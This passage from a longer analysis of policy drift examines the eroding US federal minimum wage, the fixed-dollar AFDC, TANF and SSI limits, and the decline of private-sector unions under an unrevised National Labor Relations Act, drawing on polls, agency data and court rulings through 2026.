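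In 2021, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, they tried to include a $15 minimum wage in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the provision did not belong in such a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders forced a vote anyway and lost 42 to 58, with eight members of the Democratic caucus voting against him. Unlike the 2014 attempt, which had a majority but not the 60 votes it needed, this one lacked a majority, at least for that amount and that procedure.

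The polls partly explain the discrepancy, since most of the people who opposed $15 in the Pew survey still wanted more than $7.25. Members of Congress also disagree about the amount. In 2021, the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Tom Cotton proposed $10, tied to stricter checks on workers' immigration status. Many lawmakers would accept some increase, but no single proposal has had 60 votes in the Senate. While they disagree, the rate stays at $7.25, which is the outcome that opponents of any increase want.

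Business associations, the main organised opponents, argue that a higher minimum reduces hiring. Alexander Acosta, Donald Trump's first labour secretary, objected that a federal increase would let high-wage states impose their costs on the others. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would prefer no minimum wage, makes a more careful version of this argument. It projects that a $17 minimum in 2031 would equal 56% of the national median wage but 75 to 80% of the local median wage in the hardest-hit metropolitan areas, most of them rural, where inexperienced workers might lose their jobs.

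Forecasts of job losses from a higher minimum wage vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that a $15 minimum by 2025 would raise the pay of 17 million workers and lift 1.3 million people out of poverty, while about 1.3 million workers would lose their jobs. It gave a two-thirds chance that job losses would fall between roughly zero and 3.7 million. The Economic Policy Institute, which has ties to unions, points to later research that found little or no job loss where the minimum was at least 59% of the median wage. California's minimum for fast-food chains has been $20 since April 2024, about 74% of the state's median wage, and the institute cites studies that found it had almost no effect on jobs. Cato concludes from the wider literature that minimum wage increases do reduce employment.

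This dispute concerns rates of $15 and above. A minimum of $11.36, which would only offset inflation since 2009, would equal about 46% of the national median wage. That share would be higher in poor regions, but concern about job losses is a much weaker argument against adjusting the rate for inflation than against raising it to $17 or $25.

So people noticed the erosion, said they disliked it and supported bills to reverse it. This fits obstruction better than inattention as an explanation. Still, a poll does not measure how much people care. Very few voters earn $7.25, so few see their own pay change when an increase fails, and a senator who votes against one probably risks little.

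### An open repeal

In October 2026 Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote that the federal minimum wage "was effectively repealed over the last 17 years". The conservative website Townhall quoted the remark with approval, although it can equally be read as a complaint.

Opponents of the federal minimum wage would need a House majority, the president's signature and, under the usual rules, 60 Senate votes to repeal it. They would also have to vote publicly to abolish a wage that most voters in their own party consider too low. Blocking an increase takes only 41 senators, and the minimum has lost a third of its value without opponents ever having to call a vote on that loss.

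Furman's comparison has limits. Alabama, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Tennessee have no minimum wage law of their own, so a real repeal would leave most workers there without any legal minimum wage. It would also end employers' duty to top up tipped workers' pay to $7.25 an hour. Congress can now restore the lost value by changing one number in the existing statute, but after a repeal it would have to rebuild the system, including the list of covered employers and the inspectors.

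### What the states did

States may set minimum wages above the federal one. The number of states using the federal rate fell from 36 in January 2010 to 20 in 2026, and the other 30 states and the District of Columbia now require more. Cato counted 24 states at $12 or above in January 2026, including 16 at $15 or above. Washington had the highest state rate, at $17.13, and the District of Columbia required $17.95.

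Some state legislatures raised their minimum wages under pressure from the Fight for $15, a campaign that began among fast-food workers. In other states, voters approved increases through ballot measures. In 2020 about 61% of Florida's voters approved a gradual rise to $15, on the same day that most of the state's voters chose Trump. Voters in Nebraska approved $15 in 2022, and those in Missouri and Alaska did so in 2024. Ballot measures let supporters bypass a hostile legislature, but most of the 20 states that still use $7.25 do not allow citizens to propose laws this way.

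Many states have also dealt with the cause of the erosion by adjusting their minimums automatically. According to the Economic Policy Institute, 19 states and the District of Columbia adjust them for inflation, and Connecticut follows average wages. But legislatures can undo this. Missouri voters approved a $15 minimum for 2026, with annual adjustments after that, and in 2025 the legislature cancelled the adjustments but kept the $15 rate. From 2027, inflation will reduce its value unless the state raises it again.

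As a result, legal protection now depends heavily on where people live. The highest state minimum was 18% above the federal rate in January 2010 and 136% above it in January 2026. Cato estimates that 41.1% of working-age Americans live where the minimum is at least $15, and 37.5% where it is $7.25.

### Whether the federal floor became unnecessary

Cato uses the same data to argue that the frozen federal rate is misleading. Its average of the minimum wages that apply across the country, weighted by working-age population, rose from $7.45 in January 2010 to $12.13 in January 2026, an 8% increase after inflation. Townhall gives more credit to the market, arguing that employers raised pay as they competed for workers, so the federal floor lost its purpose without harming anyone.

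Cato's average of $12.13 fairly describes the country as a whole, but it combines two very different groups. If 37.5% of people live under a $7.25 minimum, the average for everyone else is about $15.06. The legal minimum for the first group has lost about a third of its value since 2010, regardless of increases elsewhere.

Townhall's argument holds up better in one respect, because few workers earn $7.25 or less even in the states that use the federal rate. In 2024 their share of hourly workers was 2.2% in Louisiana, 1.7% in Texas and 1.5% in Mississippi, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and tips may have raised the pay of many of them. Market wages have clearly risen above the federal minimum. Townhall also points out that the median wage is far above the minimum, but this is weak evidence because a minimum wage doesn't protect the median worker.

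The pay of low-wage workers is a better test of whether market wages have made a higher federal minimum redundant. CEPR reports that about 26% of workers in Mississippi and 25% in Louisiana earn less than $15 an hour, compared with about 9% nationally. The Economic Policy Institute finds that the 55 million workers in the 20 states are nearly twice as likely as workers elsewhere to earn less than $15. It also estimates that a federal minimum of $12.62, its figure for the 1968 peak, would raise the pay of about 12 million people, which suggests that market wages have not made a minimum that high redundant.

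These comparisons do not prove that the freeze caused low pay. Mississippi is poorer than Washington and has lower prices, so its wages would probably be lower even under identical laws. The $15 line is also well above anything the federal minimum has guaranteed in recent decades. The institute cites research by Autor, Manning and Smith (2016) that links an earlier, long erosion of the federal minimum to growing pay inequality among women. This is more direct evidence that a falling minimum affects wages above it. The market has made $7.25 irrelevant for most workers, but several million people still earn less than they would if the minimum had kept its former value. A minimum that affects almost nobody's pay also offers little protection if jobs become scarce and employers can offer less.

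### Proposals for the Congress of 2027

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois called a higher minimum wage "an easy way to start", and a Los Angeles Times column, *The Democrats’ first ‘affordability’ remedy should be raising the federal minimum wage* (2026), urged the party to put it first on its agenda.

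Several bills from the previous Congress could serve as models, though members would have to reintroduce them. The Raise the Wage Act of 2025 would have raised the minimum wage to $17 by 2030 and then tied it to median wages. The Give America a Raise Act would have raised it to $20 by 2029. The Living Wage for All Act, introduced in April 2026, would have raised it to $25 by 2031 and eventually kept it at two-thirds of the median wage. Oakford (2026), in *Federal Employment Standards as the Foundation of Economic Security*, recommends the same ratio but a slower path, reaching $20 by 2030 or $25 by 2038.

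Any of these bills would need 60 votes in the Senate, unless senators change the rule, and then Trump's signature. His administration has shown no interest in an increase and has rescinded a $15 minimum that President Biden had set for federal contractors. But the last increase also passed under a Republican president. Democrats won both chambers in 2006, and in May 2007 they attached a higher minimum wage and tax cuts for small firms to a war funding bill that President George W. Bush wanted to sign. That law raised the rate by 41%, from $5.15 to $7.25, but did not index it to inflation.

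## American cash aid with amounts fixed in dollars

Comparing American cash aid payments can show how much difference indexation makes, because Congress indexed some and left others fixed in dollars. In one programme it did both. Federal minimum wage law does not allow this comparison because it contains no automatic adjustment.

### Aid to Families with Dependent Children

In 1935 Congress began sharing the cost of state cash aid for needy children without a father's support. The programme, later called Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), came to support mostly single mothers and their children. The federal government paid at least half the cost of benefits, with no upper limit, but each state decided how much a family received. The original bill would have required states to provide "a reasonable subsistence compatible with decency and health", but Congress added that they had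 to do so only as far as practicable.

Between 1970 and 1996, the maximum benefit for a family of three lost 45% of its real value in the median state, according to *Aid to Families with Dependent Children*, a statistical history by ASPE, the federal health department's research office. The benefit lost real value in every state, and only California and Hawaii had losses below 20%. In January 1996, the maximum in the median state was $389 a month.

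| State | Maximum for three people, July 1970 | January 1996 | Change in dollars | Change in real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $148 | $188 | +27% | −67% |
| New Jersey | $302 | $424 | +40% | −64% |
| New York | $279 | $577 | +107% | −47% |
| Mississippi | $56 | $120 | +114% | −45% |
| California | $186 | $607 | +226% | −16% |

Prices nearly quadrupled over this period, so a typical state could more than double its benefit and still fall far behind. Most of the erosion therefore came from increases that were too small, not from a complete freeze. Some states also cut benefits outright. California lowered its maximum monthly benefit from $694 in 1990 to $607 in 1996. In 1996 dollars, the benefit fell by $232 a month over those six years, with $87 due to the cut and $145 to inflation.

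Federal law gave the benefit some protection, but not against inflation. A 1967 act required states to update their "need standards", the incomes they considered a family to need, but ASPE notes that it did not require them to raise payments. By 1996 Texas set its need standard for a family of three at $751 a month but paid at most $188. A later rule barred states from reducing payments below their 1988 dollar level, which prevented some open cuts but still let inflation reduce what the payments could buy.

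### More families, smaller benefits

Galvin and Hacker nonetheless class AFDC as expansionary drift, as they do disability insurance, because it came to support far more families than its designers had intended. The House Ways and Means Committee's *1996 Green Book* (1996), a handbook of programme data, records both trends. Between 1970 and 1995 the number of families on AFDC rose from 1.91 million to 4.87 million, while the average monthly benefit per family fell from $713 to $377 in 1995 dollars. Real spending on benefits grew by 35%:

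(4.87 ÷ 1.91) × (377 ÷ 713) = 1.35

The number of families receiving aid and the size of the benefit could move in opposite directions. States had to aid everyone who met the eligibility rules, so the caseload depended on changes in family life and the economy, while state legislatures set the benefit amount. States paid about 45% of the cost on average, so a growing caseload gave legislatures a reason to let each family's benefit shrink, although these totals cannot show how much it influenced them.

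The average benefit fell partly because the average AFDC family shrank from 4.0 people to 2.8. Benefits per person fell by only about 24% between 1970 and 1996, but this figure understates the erosion because states paid small families more per person. The maximum for a family of three is a better measure because it holds family size constant.

Galvin and Hacker attribute the growing caseload to changes outside the programme. Black southerners moved to northern cities just as unskilled jobs there became scarcer, more children were born outside marriage, and welfare rights campaigners and social workers reduced the stigma of claiming. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives from 1955 to 1995 and could prevent major cuts. Voters liked penalties for parents who did not work, but critics could not penalise those parents without also hurting the children, a problem the political scientist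 Kent Weaver called the "dual clientele trap".

Some of the growth came from rule changes, so the case is less pure than Galvin and Hacker's label suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026) describes how Congress opened the programme to some two-parent families in the 1960s, while the Supreme Court and federal officials overruled state practices that had kept other families out. The growth was also uneven. ASPE reports that the number of families on AFDC rose by 87% between 1970 and 1976, but the share of people under 65 receiving it then stayed between 5% and 7%, moving with the economy.

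Critics of AFDC still objected to the number of recipients after benefits shrank, and they believed that the programme discouraged work and marriage. After Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, they passed two bills to replace AFDC, and President Clinton vetoed both. He signed a third in August 1996.

### What the 1996 law cut and what inflation removed

The law changed the rules openly, replacing AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a block grant that gave each state a fixed sum to spend within broad limits. Families lost their entitlement to aid, and most families with an adult recipient could receive federally funded aid for no more than five years. The federal government stopped matching whatever states spent and instead provided about $16.5 billion a year. States could use the money for child care, tax credits and other services, and they could meet the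 law's work targets partly by reducing the number of families on aid.

Inflation has reduced the grant's value since then. Congress originally fixed the amount only until 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2026). Congress has never fully reauthorised the programme and has kept extending the old amount, most recently until 31 December 2026. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the grant had lost 40% of its 1997 value by 2021. It is now worth roughly $8 billion in mid-1990s dollars, about half the federal funding it replaced.

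Payments to families have eroded separately because states still set them in dollars. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found that their real value had fallen in 43 states since 1996. Thirteen of those states had cut their payments or never raised them, and payments there had lost about 53% or more of their value. Arkansas's maximum for a family of three was $204 a month in both 1990 and July 2023. New Hampshire raised its maximum from $550 in 1996 to $1,243 in 2023, outpacing inflation.

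Far fewer families now receive cash aid. For every 100 families in poverty, 68 received it in 1996 and 21 in 2023, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trends in State TANF-to-Poverty Ratios*. In 2023, the figure ranged from 65 in California to 2 in Arkansas and Texas. Fewer than 924,000 families were on TANF in December 2025, compared with 5.1 million on AFDC at its peak in March 1994.

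Cash aid shrank mainly because states used the money for other purposes, as the 1996 law allowed. Inflation cannot explain most of the decline. The share of eligible people who received aid fell from 82% in 1995 to 47% in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the grant had lost little of its value by then. CLASP (2026), an anti-poverty organisation, calculates that cash aid fell from nearly $28 billion in 1997 to $8.4 billion in 2024, in 2025 dollars, and from 71% to 21.8% of combined federal and state spending under the programme. These figures imply that combined spending was about $39 billion in both years. States reported enough spending of their own to offset the grant's lost value, although they can count the work of charities towards that spending.

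The conservative American Enterprise Institute's *In Case of Emergency, Open Block Grant* shows that federal funding per recipient rose from $1,200 in 1995 to $8,000 in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. States also held almost $8 billion in unspent grants at the end of fiscal 2024. The frozen grant therefore did not force them to turn away so many families. But funding per recipient is a poor measure of adequacy, because it rises whenever a state removes someone from its rolls. Real federal funding per poor child fell in every state except West Virginia and Vermont. The lost value would matter most to a state that wanted to rebuild cash aid, or in a recession, when federal funding under AFDC would have grown with the caseload.

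### Supplemental Security Income

Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which Congress created in 1972, pays cash to elderly, blind and disabled people with little income or savings. The maximum monthly benefit rises with prices each year, but the limits on savings do not, and neither do the amounts of income that recipients can have before their benefits fall.

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) limits countable assets to $2,000 for a single recipient and $3,000 for a couple. Congress never indexed these limits and has left them unchanged since 1989, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Social Security Won't Let You Have a Nest Egg* (2025). First Focus on Children's *Cosponsor the SSI Savings Penalty Elimination Act* reports that Congress passed the last increase in 1984 and phased it in until 1989.

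If SSI's asset limits had been indexed to inflation from 1972, they would have reached $10,840 for an individual and $16,260 for a couple by the time The Century Foundation published *Top 5 Reasons SSI's Asset Limits Are Long Overdue for an Upgrade*. At October 2026 prices, the individual limit would be about $12,000. Indexing the $2,000 limit from 1989 instead would give about $5,600, but even by that measure the limit has lost 64% of its real value.

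The income rules have gone unchanged for longer. SSI ignores the first $20 of most monthly income and the first $65 of earnings, then reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar earned. A 2026 bill would raise these exclusions to $158 and $512, according to the consumer finance site FinanceBuzz. Both would be about 7.9 times the present amounts, close to the rise in prices since 1972.

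Disability Resources gives the example of a recipient who earns $1,000 a month. With the maximum benefit at $967, the 2025 rate, the payment is:

967 − (1,000 − 20 − 65) ÷ 2 = $509.50

With the exclusions in the bill, it would be:

967 − (1,000 − 158 − 512) ÷ 2 = $802.00

The old exclusions cost this worker $292.50 a month, or $3,510 a year, even though the benefit itself is fully indexed.

The asset limit has a more abrupt effect. Someone with $1,950 in countable savings can receive a full payment, while someone with $2,050 gets nothing until their savings fall to the limit. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities warns that many disabled children with Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025 to hold savings for children, may exceed the limit when they become adults. Some savings are exempt, but the ABLE National Resource Center (2026), which promotes special accounts for disabled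 people, considers the existing options complicated or limited.

Members of both parties have proposed higher limits. The *SSI Savings Penalty Elimination Act* (2025) would raise them to $10,000 and $20,000 and index them to inflation. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto introduced it on 1 April 2025, after an earlier version failed to become law, and it went to the Finance Committee. The broader SSI Restoration Act of 2026 would raise the income exclusions too. Both bills were still proposals in August 2026.

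### Hidden erosion or weak recipients

Social Security pensions did not suffer this erosion. Congress used to raise them by separate votes, but in 1972 it enacted an automatic adjustment for prices, which first took effect in 1975. Congress now has to vote openly for a law to stop or delay an increase, as it did in 1983 when it postponed one by six months.

Some programmes may have eroded more than others because the erosion was harder to see, or because their recipients were poor and had too little political organisation to demand updates. Comparing Social Security with AFDC favours the second explanation. Both paid a monthly sum during the high inflation of the 1970s, so the erosion should have been about equally hard to notice, yet Congress indexed Social Security pensions while states let the real value of AFDC benefits fall.

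Pensioners were numerous and well organised. AFDC recipients had the National Welfare Rights Organization, which led large protests after its founding in 1966 but went bankrupt and disbanded in 1975. Wexler and Engel, in *Historical Trends in State-Level ADC/AFDC Benefits*, date a "race to the bottom" in state benefits from that year, especially among the higher-paying states. The timing suggests that the loss of the organisation may have mattered, but prices were also rising quickly. AFDC also differed from Social Security in that states paid part of its cost and many voters disliked it, whereas pensioners had contributed to Social Security during their working lives. Even a strong organisation might have struggled to win indexation for AFDC.

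The same people receive SSI's indexed benefit and face its frozen limits, so weak organisation cannot explain why only the benefit rises with prices. Congress gave recipients an annual increase in 1974 by tying it to Social Security's, so they did not have to campaign each year to keep it. The asset limit has no such link to a popular programme, and its erosion is easy to miss because it affects only people who save, or who avoid saving for fear of losing their benefit.

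Some amounts in Social Security have also eroded, even though pensioners are a powerful constituency. Under a 1983 law, single pensioners pay tax on some of their benefits once their income passes $25,000. Congress has never indexed this threshold, so inflation exposes more pensioners to the tax. Strong organisation evidently protects monthly payments better than obscure thresholds.

Disabled people have won protection against open cuts. After the Reagan administration removed many of them from disability insurance in the early 1980s, a backlash led Congress to make such removals harder in 1984. The SSI limits have not provoked a comparable reaction, although polls show that many people support raising them. The National Academy of Social Insurance found that two-thirds of Americans favoured raising them to at least $10,000 and $20,000. The Nation's *Lawmakers May Finally Update Strict SSI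 Rules That Keep Families in Poverty* reports that six in ten supported abolishing them, and that a policy centre at the bank JPMorgan Chase had also argued for reform.

Inattention fits the SSI case better than it fits the minimum wage. Businesses organised against proposals to raise the wage, and those proposals lost recorded votes in the Senate. The SSI bills have attracted support from both parties but made little progress. Weak organisation probably contributes to the inattention, because senators who agree with the reform risk little by delaying it another year.

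## American labour law and the bargaining power of workers

American trade unions had far more political organisation than SSI recipients ever did, but the law that supports unions has also lost much of its effect. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector workers the right to form unions and bargain with their employer as a group. Congress has not substantially revised it since 1959, when almost a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union. By 2025, that share had fallen to 5.9%.

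### What the act protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects the right to join a union, bargain collectively, strike, and engage in other "concerted activities", such as protesting together about pay. It forbids employers to interfere with these rights or punish workers for using them. If a majority of the workers in a bargaining unit (often a single workplace) choose a union, that union represents all of them and the employer has to negotiate with it. The National Labor Relations Board oversees union elections and rules on violations of the act. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them.

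The act excluded farm and household workers from the start. Snead (2023), in *The Supreme Court as an Agent of Policy Drift*, recounts that many conservative Democrats voted for it only after this exclusion eased their fear that Black workers would gain new rights.

Conservatives later won two sets of amendments. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 gave workers a right to stay out of certain union activities, banned some union tactics and let states pass "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts that require every worker to pay towards the union. The Landrum-Griffin Act of 1959 targeted union corruption and made unions report more about their affairs. Both acts changed the rules openly, so any membership losses they caused are not drift. The immediate losses were small, with the membership rate falling from 34.9% in 1947 to 32.3% in 1959.

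### The fall in membership

| Year | Union members as a share of private-sector workers |
|---|---|
| 1935 | 14.2% |
| 1945 | 33.9% |
| 1953 (peak) | 35.7% |
| 1960 | 31.9% |
| 1970 | 29.1% |
| 1980 | 20.1% |
| 1990 | 11.9% |
| 2000 | 9.0% |
| 2019 | 6.2% |
| 2025 | 5.9% |

The figures up to 1970 come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Percentage of workforce that is a member of a union, private sector*. Those for 1980 to 2019 are calculated from the changes listed in the institute's *Measures of rate of decline in private-sector union membership, various periods, 1950–2019*, and the last figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The series is not fully consistent, because the early numbers come from unions' financial reports and the later ones from household surveys, but this difference could not explain a fall of this size. The worst decade was the 1980s,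 when unions lost two-fifths of their remaining share.

Neither Snead nor Galvin and Hacker estimate how much of the fall the law caused. Snead mentions technological change and the decline of manufacturing alongside the courts' decisions but does not weigh them against each other. The shift from factories to services is probably not the whole explanation. Romero and Whittaker (2023), in *A Brief Examination of Union Membership Data*, found that the number of union elections had declined in every private-sector industry, and that public-sector workers were more unionised than private-sector workers in every occupational category. The kind of work people do therefore cannot explain the gap between the sectors. Public-sector workers are outside the 1935 act, but their employers also can't move services such as schools abroad, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law.

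There may be no precise way to divide the fall in union membership between law and economics. Suppose membership would have stayed at 30% either if the economy had not changed or if Congress had updated the law to suit the new economy. Then each factor accounts for the entire fall, and it makes no sense to assign 40% to one and 60% to the other. Real shares would be less extreme, but drift always involves this kind of interaction. It is more useful to look at where the old rules stopped working.

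### Old rules in a new economy

The act organises bargaining employer by employer, which suited large factories. A union that won one election at a plant with 5,000 workers could represent them all. In a restaurant chain with 250 branches of 20 workers each, it might need 250 elections to represent the same number, and staff turnover could undo its work between elections. Only 1.8% of workers in restaurants and bars belonged to a union in 2025.

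Subcontracting also weakens workers' bargaining power, because the company that controls the work may not be the legal employer. Drivers for Battle Tested Strategies, a Californian firm that delivered Amazon's packages, joined the Teamsters union, and Amazon cancelled the firm's contract soon after. According to the National Law Review's *Two-to-One*, a regional office of the National Labor Relations Board alleged that Amazon was a joint employer and had in effect dismissed the drivers illegally. Amazon responded in September 2024 by suing the Board, claiming that the Board's structure was unconstitutional. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to halt the Board's case while Amazon's suit went ahead. If the Board's joint-employer argument fails, a company can escape a union by changing contractors.

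Employers have also campaigned against unions more aggressively. From 1948 they could require workers to attend meetings where managers argued against joining a union, as long as the managers made no threats or promises. The Board reversed that rule in November 2024, and at least 13 states have banned such meetings, as the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Puts California’s Captive Audience Ban on Ice (US)* reports. California's ban is not in force because a federal appeals court, in October 2026, upheld an order blocking it on free-speech grounds.

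Breaking labour law often costs employers little. The National Labor Relations Board can order an employer to reinstate a worker and pay lost wages, but it cannot impose a penalty as well. Suppose a firm has 500 workers who each earn $40,000 a year, and it expects a union to win them a 5% raise, which would cost it $1 million a year. If the firm illegally fires two organisers and later has to pay each of them a year's wages, it pays $80,000 plus legal fees, and the union campaign may have collapsed by then.

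The Board has one stronger remedy. If an employer's violations make a fair second election unlikely, the Board can order the employer to bargain even though the union lost the vote. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review such an order, according to the National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for October 2026* (2026).

### The Supreme Court's part

Snead argues that the Supreme Court helped to cause this drift. Officials can adapt vague rules to new circumstances by applying them creatively. The Court can prevent that by settling what a vague provision means, by stopping reformers from acting through the states or elsewhere, or by limiting what an agency may do. Snead traces all three through the Court's decisions on the 1935 act.

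The most important example began as a victory for labour. After a strike at Mackay Radio in 1935, the Board ordered the company to reinstate four strikers it had refused to take back. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in 1938, but remarked in passing that an employer may hire replacements for strikers and keep them after the strike. Senator Robert Wagner, the act's author, celebrated the case as the Board's eleventh straight win in the Supreme Court. Few employers made much use of the remark until the 1970s, when foreign competition gave them a stronger reason to confront unions, new technology made it easier to manage without union labour, and consultants offered to help them do so. President Reagan's dismissal of striking air traffic controllers in 1981 made the tactic famous, and in 1989 the Court ruled 6–3 that an airline did not have to lay off junior staff to make room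 for returning strikers with more seniority.

The limit on penalties has a similar history. It also began as a passing remark in 1938, and the Court made it binding in 1940. The Court's later decisions overruled the Board more directly:

- In 1980 it held 5–4 that full-time professors at Yeshiva University were managers and therefore outside the act. Within two years about 40 colleges moved to end bargaining with their faculty.
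- In 2002 it held 5–4 that the Board could not award lost wages to undocumented workers, although a House committee had written in 1986 that new immigration penalties should not weaken labour protections.
- In 2018 it held that employers may require workers to take disputes to private arbitration one by one, giving up class-action lawsuits.

Whether rulings count as drift depends on when their effects appeared. A new reading of an old statute is normally conversion. The 1980 and 2002 decisions fit that description because they replaced the Board's reading and immediately changed workers' position. The 2018 decision is harder to classify because, as Snead notes, it did not take away an established right.

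The rule on replacing strikers is a better case of drift. Private-sector union membership was 21.9% when the Court announced the rule in 1938 and rose to 35.7% over the next 15 years. The rule did great damage later, after employers' circumstances had changed. Snead's idea that the Court made the act vulnerable by removing its ambiguity also supports Hacker's view that precise rules drift more easily than vague ones. Galvin and Hacker treat the rulings as incremental changes that left the act's basic structure alone. That description seems too mild for the limit on penalties, which determines whether the rest of the act deters anyone.

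Snead goes further, claiming that American labour law would work very differently without the Court's intervention. This is plausible for strikes and penalties, but Snead studied one statute and chose rulings that illustrate the argument. Congress could also have overturned any of those rulings with ordinary legislation.

### Four attempts at revision

Unions and their allies tried to do so several times. A 1978 bill would have let the Board award illegally treated workers double their lost wages and would have barred offending firms from federal contracts. In the constructed example above, doubling the payment would have raised the cost of firing two organisers to only $160,000, so the loss of contracts might have deterred large employers more. The House passed the bill by a wide margin and President Carter supported it, but the Senate vote to end debate was 58 to 41, two short of the 60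 votes needed.

In the early 1990s the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, made a ban on permanently replacing strikers one of its top priorities. President George H. W. Bush opposed the ban, and it still failed in the Senate in 1994, after Bill Clinton had succeeded him, with 53 votes for ending debate and 46 against. The Employee Free Choice Act would have let workers form a union by signing cards instead of holding an election. It passed the House by 241 to 185 in 2007 but won only 51 votes in the Senate, with 48 against. Its supporters tried again in 2009, when Democrats had many more seats, but the Senate never voted on it.

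The Protecting the Right to Organize Act, or PRO Act, is the broadest of these bills. Among other things, it would reverse the 2002 ruling on undocumented workers. The House passed it by 224 to 194 in 2020 and by 225 to 206 in 2021. Republicans opposed it, and it had no prospect of winning 60 votes in the Senate.

Business groups campaigned openly against these bills, and most Americans have approved of unions in nearly every Gallup poll since 1936. People who approve of unions do not necessarily support a particular bill, but obstruction explains this record much better than inattention does.

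### Why states cannot fill the gap

States responded to the frozen minimum wage by setting higher ones. They cannot do the same for union rights, because the Supreme Court has held that the National Labor Relations Act overrides, or pre-empts, most state labour law. In *Garmon* (1959), the court barred states from regulating anything that the act protects or prohibits. In *Machinists* (1976), it extended the bar to conduct that Congress had meant to leave to "the free play of economic forces". Together, the two rulings prevent states from regulating almost all dealings between unions and private employers.

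The politics of pre-emption have reversed since then. In the 1950s the Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, supported a bill to give states more authority, while liberals feared that southern states would use it to destroy unions and worsen racial discrimination. The bill passed the House by 241 to 155 but died in the Senate. By the 2000s California was trying to stop certain employers from spending state money on campaigns for or against unions. The Chamber led the legal challenge, and the Supreme Court struck the provisions down by 7 to 2 in 2008. The Court had earlier unanimously stopped Wisconsin from refusing state contracts to firms that repeatedly broke labour law. Unions had welcomed pre-emption when federal law was strong, but it prevented them from turning to the states when federal law was weak.

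### Worker centres and employment law

Reformers could still act where the federal law did not apply. Daniel Galvin has documented how states passed a growing number of employment laws over six decades, while federal labour law stood still. Employment law gives rights to individual workers, such as a minimum wage or protection from discrimination, and the state or the worker enforces them. Labour law protects workers' power to negotiate their own terms.

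New organisations formed around these individual rights. Worker centres, part of a movement that some writers call "alt-labor", help immigrants, day labourers, domestic workers and others whom unions have struggled to reach or the federal act excludes. They publicise abuses, organise protests and lobby states and cities, but they do not claim to represent a workforce in negotiations. Unions have also adapted. The AFL-CIO set up Working America, a political campaigning group with more than three million members who pay no dues, and the Service Employees International Union organised and funded the Fight for $15.

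These efforts have won higher wages for many people, but Galvin and Hacker think they cannot replace a working labour law. A minimum wage law gives workers no say over schedules, staffing or pay above the minimum. Someone also has to enforce it, and workers paid less than the minimum may not know their rights or have time to pursue them. Unions collect dues from their members, whereas worker centres often depend on foundation grants and compete for them. Employment laws therefore create few organisations able to defend them against opponents. These laws may also weaken unions slightly, since some economists argue that people have less reason to join a union if the state provides similar protection for free.

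### The Board without a quorum

In January 2025 President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the Board. That left two members, and the Board needed three to decide cases. Hundreds of cases stalled, as the Los Angeles Times' *NLRB sues California over new law empowering state agency* (2025) reported, and the Board could not order employers to bargain. Another member's term expired in August. The rights in the statute had not changed since the year before, but the statute lost effect because of a presidential decision and not a change in the economy, so this was not drift in the strict sense.

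New York and California passed laws in 2025 to let their own agencies take over some of the National Labor Relations Board's work. California's law applied if, for example, the Board lacked a quorum, lost its independence or unduly delayed a case. CalMatters' *A new California law gives the state more power over workplaces* reported that William Gould, who chaired the Board under President Clinton, thought the state laws were "a dead letter" in court unless the Supreme Court changed its mind. Business groups argued that dozens of state labour laws "would overlap and collide". This objection is reasonable for permanent state systems, but less so for state agencies that fill in when the Board can't decide cases.

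The courts mostly ruled as Gould predicted. The Board sued both states, and Amazon, which faced a complaint under New York's law, sued separately. On 26 December 2025 a federal court blocked most of California's law. It reasoned that the Board keeps its authority even without a quorum, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court (Mostly) Blocks California's Push Into Labor Law*. Pierson-Scheinberg (2026) explains in *Court Grants Partial Preliminary Injunction On AB 288 Enforcement* that California may still act if a court has stopped the Board from handling a case or if a worker has lost federal coverage. In August 2026 the Board asked the court to block the law permanently.

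New York lost more completely. Mondaq's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins New York State’s Effort To Replace The NLRB* reports that in July 2026 a federal court permanently barred the state's law under *Garmon* and said that worries about the Board's effectiveness were a matter for Congress. By then the Board had its quorum back. It now has three Republicans and one Democrat. According to the National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for July 2026* (2026), the new majority will probably revisit earlier decisions on bargaining and remedies. Such decisions would be conversion, and workers would have to contest them under the same statute and pre-emption rules.

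### Erosion that weakens its opponents

Unions are more vulnerable to policy drift than pensioners' organisations because the protection they want to restore is also what lets them recruit. A pensioner whose benefit loses value still has a vote, and pensioners' organisations do not shrink because prices rise. When forming a union becomes harder, unions have fewer members, and so less money for lawyers and lobbyists. Strikes become rarer and less threatening, and employers have less reason to accept a compromise in Congress. The law then stays as it is, and the next campaign to change it starts with fewer members. Private-sector unions had 7.4 million members in 2025, but would have had about 45 million at the 1953 membership rate.

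It is hard to measure how much this process has contributed to the stalemate. Senate support fell from 58 votes in 1978 to 53 in 1994 and 51 in 2007 as union membership declined, but Democrats also held fewer seats in the later years. Unions failed to change the law even when about a fifth of private-sector workers belonged to them, so the Senate's rules were enough to block reform before the worst membership losses. The House passed the PRO Act twice when membership was near its lowest. Public-sector unions, with another 7.3 million members, have kept organised labour politically important.

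Few groups other than unions have both the money and the motive to fight for a new labour law, and Galvin and Hacker consider worker centres financially weaker than unions. If unions shrink further, campaigners for a higher minimum wage and wider health insurance will also lose one of their main allies.

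## British pensions, benefits and tax thresholds

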